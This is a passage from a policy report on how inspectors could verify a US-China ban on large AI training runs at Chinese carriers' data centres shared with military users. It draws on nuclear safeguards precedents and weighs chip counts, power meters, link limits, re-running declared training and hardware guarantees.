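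Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement has worked. The agreement forbids the IAEA to publish most of what it learns in India, so there is no public account of how often Tarapur has run under safeguards or how closely its figures balanced. Publishing a yearly count of campaigns, with the total amount of material in each, would help a good deal and reveal little about the weapons programme.

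The United States later preferred a dedicated building to a shared one with inspectors present some of the time, when it had the choice. Its 2010 arrangement with India allowed reprocessing of fuel covered by their nuclear trade agreement only in two new plants under IAEA inspection, according to Chellaney (2010), *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*. The United States also kept the right to suspend its consent to the reprocessing.

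### What critics made of the plan

Bush administration officials defended the plan as credible because it covered more than a token number of plants and its safeguards were permanent. A plant can be removed from the list only if India and the IAEA agree that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. But the agreement also mentions, without defining them, "corrective measures" that India may take to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are cut off.

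Many critics worried more about the facilities that stayed outside inspection. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) warned in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* that the plan could let India quickly expand its production of weapons material. Chari, of the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies in New Delhi, estimated that four of the eight excluded reactors could in theory produce about 280 kg of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs. The estimate is not evidence that India has used the reactors this way.

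In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (2016), Robertson and Carlson argued that India's plan had not produced separate civilian and military programmes. Carlson had run Australia's nuclear safeguards office. They found that some civilian plants were under safeguards, others were not, and military plants formed a third group. The connections between the three groups were not transparent. Some civilian plants might add to India's stock of weapons-usable material outside safeguards, even while operating within the agreement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported Carlson's point that safeguarded material can go into plants normally outside safeguards, and unsafeguarded material can go into plants under safeguards.

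The prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam is the clearest example of the middle group. India called it a research project when it refused safeguards in 2006. The 500-megawatt reactor reached criticality, the point at which it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in April 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). It is meant to generate electricity for the public, but it will also produce plutonium that inspectors do not count.

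Robertson and Carlson wanted India to give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to produce material outside safeguards, and to put the most sensitive parts of its civilian industry under continuous safeguards. Their criticism is persuasive about India's total stock of plutonium, but less damaging to the narrower claim that inspectors can keep track of what India has declared. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India had "remained in peaceful activities", as it did for Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA cannot conclude that all of India's nuclear material is in peaceful use, a conclusion it can reach for countries such as Japan, which accept safeguards on all their nuclear material along with the Additional Protocol.

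With a list of civilian data centres in China, inspectors might likewise be able to confirm that the declared halls did what the carrier said they did, but they would know nothing about the rest. Negotiators also face the risk that Beijing could copy India's rule on strategic sites, in which case one closed hall would be enough to take a carrier's whole site off the list.

### The plants that China offers

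China's nuclear industry is a closer parallel to the carriers, because the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation serves both the civilian and the military programme. Like the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, China has no duty to accept safeguards at home. Under a voluntary offer agreement in force since 1989, it decides which plants to offer and the IAEA selects from among them.

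This establishes little. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had either remained in peaceful use or been withdrawn by the governments as their agreements allowed. India can take a plant off its list only with the IAEA's consent. China can withdraw material from inspection under the terms of its offer, and the IAEA's finding would not suggest a violation if it did.

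China brought an Additional Protocol into force in March 2002, before any of the other four nuclear powers, according to the NPT Briefing Book. This counts in Beijing's favour, although it chose which measures of the Model Additional Protocol to accept. Its record shows that it will admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive industry run by state companies if it can pick the buildings. Sceptics of civilian-only AI inspection expect it to set the same condition, and the nuclear precedent supports them.

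A nuclear-armed state can open more of its sites to inspection than China does. The British government has reported that its agreement allows safeguards on all the relevant nuclear material in its facilities except where it invokes national security, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. It also reported that all enrichment and reprocessing in the country had taken place under international safeguards. British plants are open to inspection by default, while China opens only the plants it chooses to offer. The default would matter a great deal in an AI agreement too, because if every large data centre were open unless excluded, Beijing would have to announce each exclusion, and other governments could count them.

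### What a kilogram has that a calculation lacks

The nuclear arrangements work as well as they do mainly because inspectors can weigh and sample the thing they are looking for. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and keep an account for each one:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, the books show 80 kg. If inspectors then measure 79.5 kg, they have to decide whether the half kilogram unaccounted for is a measurement error or a theft, but they don't have to rely on anyone's account of the plant's purpose.

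The method has limits even for plutonium. A large commercial reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and they are continuously present at the largest plants. Under the older rules that India's agreement follows, routine access to a reactor increases with the amount of nuclear material, from no visits a year for the smallest quantities to access at any time for the largest.

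Inspectors can also tell from a sample what the material is suitable for. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5% in its fissile isotope, while weapons typically use about 90%. A swab can pick up uranium particles long after a plant has stopped work. Nerve agents also leave persistent, recognisable breakdown products, so a five-day delay does not ruin a chemical inspection.

| Feature | Nuclear or chemical site | Data centre |
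|---|---|---|
| Objects to count | Fuel assemblies and containers | AI chips, each with an identity number |
| A total that should balance | Kilograms received, shipped and in stock | Hours of chip time available and used |
| Physical sign of the purpose | Enrichment level, or a listed chemical | None in the chip |
| Trace after the work stops | Particles and residues | Mostly records the operator keeps |
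| Switching between users | Plant wash-out | A software command |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Quick, for a trained model |

A data centre shares the first two features. Each chip can do only so much work in an hour, so an inspector can compare the hours available with the hours that the operator's records account for. But the work, unlike the chips, is not physical. If 10% of the hours were missing from the records, inspectors would know that the chips might have done something else, but they could not weigh the missing hours to find out what it was.

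The last four features matter most for a civilian-only regime. A chip that has analysed radar images for the army is physically the same as one that has recommended films, and the next job overwrites its memory. Exit checks like those at chemical sites would detect a truck full of chips but not a computing job sent over a network. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can still swab for traces after the work has ended, an AI inspector therefore depends on records and measurements made while the job was running.

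The comparison is somewhat unfair to data centres, because nuclear safeguards also depend on records. Operators must keep records of their nuclear material and plant operations for at least two years, and inspectors check these against their own measurements. A data centre's logs could serve the same purpose if inspectors could check them against an independent measurement.

India also had a reason to cooperate. The preamble to its agreement describes access to the international fuel market as "an essential basis" of its consent to safeguards, and foreign suppliers could cut off that fuel if India broke its commitments. China has no comparable incentive to separate military from civilian computing. Access to advanced American chips would be the nearest equivalent, but it would become less attractive as Chinese manufacturers caught up.

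Chemical inspectors have another advantage because their convention lists the chemicals that matter. A laboratory can report whether a sample contains any of them without describing anything else in it. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent list for AI. A rule against training runs above a certain size could allow a similar yes-or-no check, because an inspector could ask whether any job had exceeded the limit.

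## How managed access could work at a carrier's data centre

Suppose Washington and Beijing have agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and Beijing has declared a carrier's data centre with 20 halls. Banks, hospitals and software companies rent computing in 18 of them. An army research institute rents the other two, which the agreement allows Beijing to close to inspectors. On a routine visit, they must find out whether anyone at the site has broken the ban, without learning what the army is working on or exposing the other tenants' secrets.

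Nobody has carried out such an inspection, but researchers have designed most of its parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of methods and concludes that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who can walk through a building and read the code need few new devices, while those who must stay outside need equipment that mostly does not exist yet. A site with both civilian and military computing needs both approaches.

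### Declaring the site and checking the building

The carrier starts by listing its halls, the AI chips in each and the halls it wants closed to inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider such a list much less sensitive than a record of what the chips do, because a competitor cannot copy a model from a chip count. A rival could use the list to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

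The carrier also has to account for the jobs in the open halls, for instance with placement logs that its scheduling software could keep. Under what Scher and Thiergart call cryptographic escrow, the carrier gives inspectors the full log in encrypted form and later unlocks only the entries they choose. The carrier cannot rewrite an entry after learning which ones they want. Inspectors learn roughly how many jobs there were and the details of a few. The cryptography is standard, but no carrier keeps its logs this way for foreign inspectors.

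Next, inspectors compare the building with its plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also trace the power cables and fibre lines, which matter later for the closed halls. The check needs no new technology, but it would reveal the site's layout, its power supply and some of its physical security, all of which would help a saboteur. The host could reduce the risk by keeping the drawings on site. The check is easiest before the walls are finished, so the many data centres under construction in China would be better candidates than old ones.

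### Counting and sealing the chips

In the open halls, inspectors pick chips at random and check their serial numbers against the list. An operator could copy a serial number onto another chip, so Scher and Thiergart would prefer that each chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Many AI chips already have something like this, but it is unclear whether the keys would be safe from a government that tried to extract them.

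Seals and cameras help keep the count accurate between visits. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the racks, and both sides would watch the doors used to move equipment in and out. A seal cannot stop anyone from moving a chip, but inspectors can ask about a broken one.

A power meter offers a rough check on the chip count. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A hall with 2,000 of them should need about 2.6 megawatts at full load. If it draws 3.5 megawatts, the operator has to explain the extra 0.9 megawatts, which could power about 700 undeclared chips. The check works poorly in a hall that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

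Counting the chips also reveals who made them and how full the site is. Beijing may consider the makers' names sensitive, since the carriers' public tenders often leave them out. Baker and colleagues would limit what inspectors learn with rules borrowed from nuclear inspections. Host staff would accompany inspectors everywhere, inspectors would read their instruments only on site, and the host could take apart a random sample of the instruments to check for hidden functions.

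### What random visits can and cannot find

As with the rooms in a chemical weapons inspection, inspectors can choose some of the open halls at random instead of entering them all. Suppose that two of the 20 halls are breaking the rules, all 20 are open, and inspectors choose five. The chance that they enter at least one of the offending halls is

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) ≈ 45%

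A second visit with a fresh random choice raises this to about 70%, and five visits raise it to about 95%. The calculation assumes that the violation continues between visits and that inspectors recognise it when they see it.

If the two halls breaking the ban are the closed ones, inspectors have no chance of catching the violation, however often they return. The agreement therefore has to limit the closed halls' chips, power and connections to other machines so that those halls cannot break the ban.

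A closed hall with a capacity of 8 EFLOPS would be equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, or 9% of the capacity China Telecom reported in March 2026. Running at 35% of its theoretical speed, it would need about 413 days to perform 10^26 operations, by the formula used earlier for excluded computing. Inspectors visiting every three months would come at least four times before the run ended. If the ban instead applied above 10^25 operations, the hall could reach the threshold in 41 days. It would have to shrink to the equivalent of about 900 H100s to give a year's warning.

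Inspectors can enforce the limit on chips by checking the hall before the army moves in, then counting equipment at the door as it enters and leaves. American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of missile factories in a similar way, and Scher and Thiergart think data centres could adopt the method within two years. Beijing would have to reveal how many chips the army has in the hall, or at least an upper limit.

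A meter on the power line outside the hall checks this number. The 8,000 H100s would draw about 10.4 megawatts. A continuous reading could show when the army was busy, so the meter could instead report only whether the hall had stayed under its limit. But a fixed power limit allows more computing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After two years, new chips on the same power supply could finish the run in 161 days, so the agreement would have to specify the chips as well or lower the power limit regularly.

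### Limiting the links out of a closed hall

Links between closed halls matter because connected halls could train a model together. Two closed halls of this size, perfectly connected, would finish the run in about 207 days, and ten would finish it in 41. One closed hall would use up nearly all of the roughly 9,000 H100s that an agreement could exclude across China while still giving a year's warning. Beijing could have more than one only if inspectors were confident that the halls could not train a model together.

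Scher and Thiergart base their proposed limit on a difference between training a model and using it. Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to all its weights, while a group of chips answering questions only needs to pass text in and out. For Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, they calculated that a group of 128 chips would exchange about 131 gigabytes of updates per second with other groups during training, but would need only 85 kilobytes of text per second to stay busy answering questions.

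Newer training methods narrow this gap by having chips share updates less often and compress them first. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold saving from each, which cuts the traffic to about 13 megabytes per second. They then proposed a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second for each group of 128 chips. That is enough for text but would make shared training about 100 times slower. Loading Llama would take 75 days at that speed, so the operator would also need short periods of fast access, perhaps every two days. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that a limit this tight would rule out some services involving images or video.

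The limit is harder to apply to a closed hall, because inspectors cannot check how the army has grouped the chips inside. They can limit only the cables that leave the room. An 8,000-chip hall contains about 62 groups of 128, which together would need about 5.3 megabytes of text per second to serve outside users. Training shared with another hall needs about 13 megabytes per second, whatever the size of the hall. That is about 150 times what one group needs to serve users, but only about 2.5 times what the whole hall needs. A link fast enough for the whole hall to serve outside users would therefore hardly slow shared training.

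Compressing the text would close much of the gap. Without compression, the army would have to choose between a hall that works mostly on its own, which could manage with 1 megabit per second, and a smaller hall that serves users elsewhere. At 1 megabit per second, a closed hall could take in enough text to keep fewer than 200 chips busy. Sending a one-terabyte model out at that speed would take about three months, although somebody could still carry it out on a drive.

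### Re-running a sample of the declared work

In the open halls, inspectors can also check whether the jobs in the log happened as described. As a model trains, the operator regularly saves a copy of its weights and records which data it used between copies. Inspectors choose a few of these intervals at random. For each one, a separate computing facility starts from the first saved copy, repeats the training on the same data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

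If the operator had invented a tenth of the intervals, inspectors who re-ran 20 at random would have an 88% chance of picking at least one invented interval. For a run with 1,000 intervals, re-running 20 would take about 2% of the original computing. A match would confirm the size of the job, and the facility could also be used to answer agreed questions about the model or its training data.

The facility would hold the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore divide control of it between the inspectors and the host. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, so they can trust the results. The host guards the room, supervises the operators and controls every connection to the outside, so that little more than "match" or "no match" can leave. A tenant would reveal almost nothing unless the arrangement failed, in which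 case it could lose the whole model.

No such facility exists, and one built for China would also have a hardware problem. Training results depend slightly on the hardware, so inspectors would want to repeat the work on the same type of chip. As the carriers move to Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to rely on machines from the country they were inspecting. According to Baker and colleagues, the inspectors could ask the operator to convert the code to run on hardware they trust, or compare results across several kinds of chip. One expert they interviewed thought that simulating the chip in software would be about 10,000 times slower, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

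The carrier may also lack the material needed to re-run training, because it rents machines to tenants who train their own models and would normally have no right to their data or saved weights. It would have to require access to both in its contracts with any tenant that rents enough chips for a large run. Some tenants will also use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving that work to ordinary processors, or letting inspectors read the code where it is not sensitive.

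Re-running also cannot account for every chip-hour. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accepted every claim that extra operations were repeated calculations, operators could hide undeclared work, but rejecting all such claims would mean wrongly accusing honest operators.

### Which steps are ready

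*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each one is to use. A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering work but no basic research. Scher and Thiergart had earlier estimated how long many of the same mechanisms would take to design and install.

| Step | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Ansari, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register the chips | Under a year | Near-term |
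| Inspect the building and count | Possible immediately | Deployable now |
| Recognise work from power and network readings | Under two years, with brief access to the code | Deployable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it may try to deceive |
| Limit links with outside equipment | Under two years | Near-term |
| Re-run declared work | One to five years | Needs research |
| Build guarantees into the hardware | Two to five years | Needs research |

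Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in their own estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. But both assessments conclude that the steps that send people into a building are ready, while those that would make such visits unnecessary are not. Ansari found the same pattern across treaty verification, where the most useful mechanisms are the least mature.

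The readings in the third row deserve some caution. In tests, software that monitored power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for power readings alone.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

Hardware guarantees are certifying processors of the kind Aarne and Petrie would add to AI chips. In the version Scher and Thiergart find most promising for the near future, the processor sits beside the chip in a tamper-proof box, and opening the box would destroy the chip. The processor could count operations, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job.

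Both governments would have to trust the processor, and Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make that possible. Engineers from both countries could design it together and justify each choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Or each chip could have two processors, one from each side, and lock itself if they disagreed. Each side could also build the boxes for the other side's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

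The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one finished device in every 1,000 in great detail. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 100 compromised devices, it would be under 10%. Sampling would therefore be more likely to detect a plot to train a large model, which needs thousands of compromised chips, than a plot to copy an existing model, which might need only one.

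No device is likely to survive every attack by a government that has it in its own laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals work the same way. Inspectors cannot enter a closed hall to look for this evidence, but they could choose devices by number and have the army bring them to the door with their memory erased.

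These guarantees would take years to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chips, then another four years before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review appeared, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Most of these features have been designed for American chips, and a carrier might own few of those by then.

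### Why Scher and Thiergart would not share the site

Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on the same site as sensitive military facilities, because inspectors might learn military secrets and the host would resist their visits. They also advise against sharing a site with other computing. Power readings are of little use if ordinary servers share the supply, and cutting power to the AI chips in an emergency would also cut off, say, a hospital's records. They think governments could achieve both kinds of separation within one to two years.

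The carriers' sites can conflict with both pieces of advice. Carriers need ordinary servers for their phone networks and general cloud customers, and their security users may rent space in the same building. Moving all of that out would be expensive. A cheaper compromise would give each hall of AI chips its own power line, meter and emergency switch. That would deal with most of the problems caused by ordinary servers, but it would do little about those caused by military users, because inspectors would still pass the army's rooms on every visit.

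### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

All of this assumes that better technology brings the two sides closer to an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts this. The paper considers an agreement much like the one in this example, in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance.

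The data that would prove compliance would also help a rival estimate how fast a country could mobilise its computing and identify which sites do national security work. Better analysis makes the data more useful for both purposes. The inspected government also has to worry about what a rival with better tools could learn from stored records years later. It therefore restricts the data, which leaves inspectors less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then present that uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify it. The other side demands more access, which raises the same concerns again.

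Daley supports the political part of the argument with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley proposes requiring that compliance data be "filterable". Inspectors should be able to separate the fact they need from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore the rest. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. A recent project measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, far short of a whole inspection regime. Some leakage is unavoidable, and the filter itself is a form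 of monitoring.

The most hopeful reply comes from Harack (2026), who argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. The shared computing facility is an example, since the host controls everything that leaves the room. It has not been tested in practice, so on current evidence Daley's caution is better founded than Harack's optimism.

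But the cycle is strongest where inspectors need a continuous stream of data. Hourly power readings from a closed hall produce 8,760 figures a year, which a rival could compare with the dates of military exercises. A monthly statement that the hall stayed under its limit produces 12 yes-or-no answers, from which a rival would learn little more than whether the army kept to the limit. Limits on chips, power and links are therefore close to what Daley asks for, because inspectors check the hall's capacity instead of asking about the army's work.

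They are also open to the criticism that a limit based on current training methods will fail as those methods change, which might be right. Daley recommends testing such claims jointly, using scenarios agreed in advance and reporting the uncertainty of the results. An international group of seismologists did similar work for two decades before the 1996 treaty that banned all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

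### Three settlements

Negotiators who accepted that some of China's AI computing will serve the army would have three main arrangements to choose from.

| | Closed halls with limits | Security users on separate sites | Checks on chips without entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors can establish** | What the open halls ran, and that the closed halls are too small or too isolated to break the ban | What any hall at a civilian site ran | Whether each covered chip kept the rules, whoever used it |
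| **What the host reveals** | The size and location of the army's halls | Little at civilian sites, but the separate sites may attract attention | Short signed statements, if the hardware is sound |
| **What is missing** | Tested link limits | A reason for Beijing to move its users | The hardware |

Closed halls with limits could start soonest, because inspectors can already count chips and read meters. They suit an agreement with a high threshold, because a lower cap on training requires smaller closed halls, and at some point the army would find them too small to be useful. The agreement would also need to cap the number of closed halls, or Beijing could close another whenever inspectors raised a difficult question.

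Moving security users to separate sites would make a carrier's data centre much easier to inspect. Inspectors could visit any of the 20 halls at random and would have a chance of finding a violation in each. China's secrecy law already pushes classified work towards separate systems. But a separate military site would be an obvious target in a war, and it would run against military-civil fusion. The move also wouldn't reveal contractors whose army connections the carrier didn't know about. If the agreement is meant to cap training, it would also have to limit the new sites, because the computing excluded from inspection would continue there.

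Checking the chips without entering the data centre would be the best solution in theory. It would treat a bank and an army unit alike and keep foreigners out of both. But the United States and China would have to trust the same hardware, at a time when Washington is trying to keep its best chips out of China and Beijing is trying to do without them.

Beijing could first accept limits on closed halls at existing sites, then keep security users out of the new sites it declares, and later replace some visits with hardware checks if the hardware proves reliable. Starting with the hardware would delay any inspection until the 2030s.

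### How the arrangement could fail

The most predictable failure is that the limits go out of date. As chips and training methods improve, a hall that was harmless when the agreement began could be a concern three years later. The agreement would need a fixed date each year for revising the limits. Without one, the side that benefited from the old limits could refuse to discuss them.

Baker and colleagues note that small amounts of unexplained computing in declared halls and elsewhere might together be enough for a large run, even if each stayed below the level at which inspectors would react. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the trigger for each check at half the amount that would matter overall. A wider margin means more false alarms, and an honest operator of an inefficient hall may be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

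Timing matters as much as accuracy. Daley points out that if a regime discovers a banned run only after someone has copied the model, it provides information but no warning. The 413 days in the example are useful only if inspectors keep to their schedule. A host that postponed two quarterly visits in a row, for whatever reason, would use up nearly half of that time.

The two governments also need to agree beforehand on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, and then demand closer checks on the machines involved. If doubts remained, inspectors could ask the operator to pause those machines, and the other government could impose partial penalties. For a closed hall, an intermediate step might be to have the army switch the chips off while inspectors watched the power meter from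 the corridor. This would stop the work while the governments tried to resolve the dispute, though it would not show what the hall had been doing.
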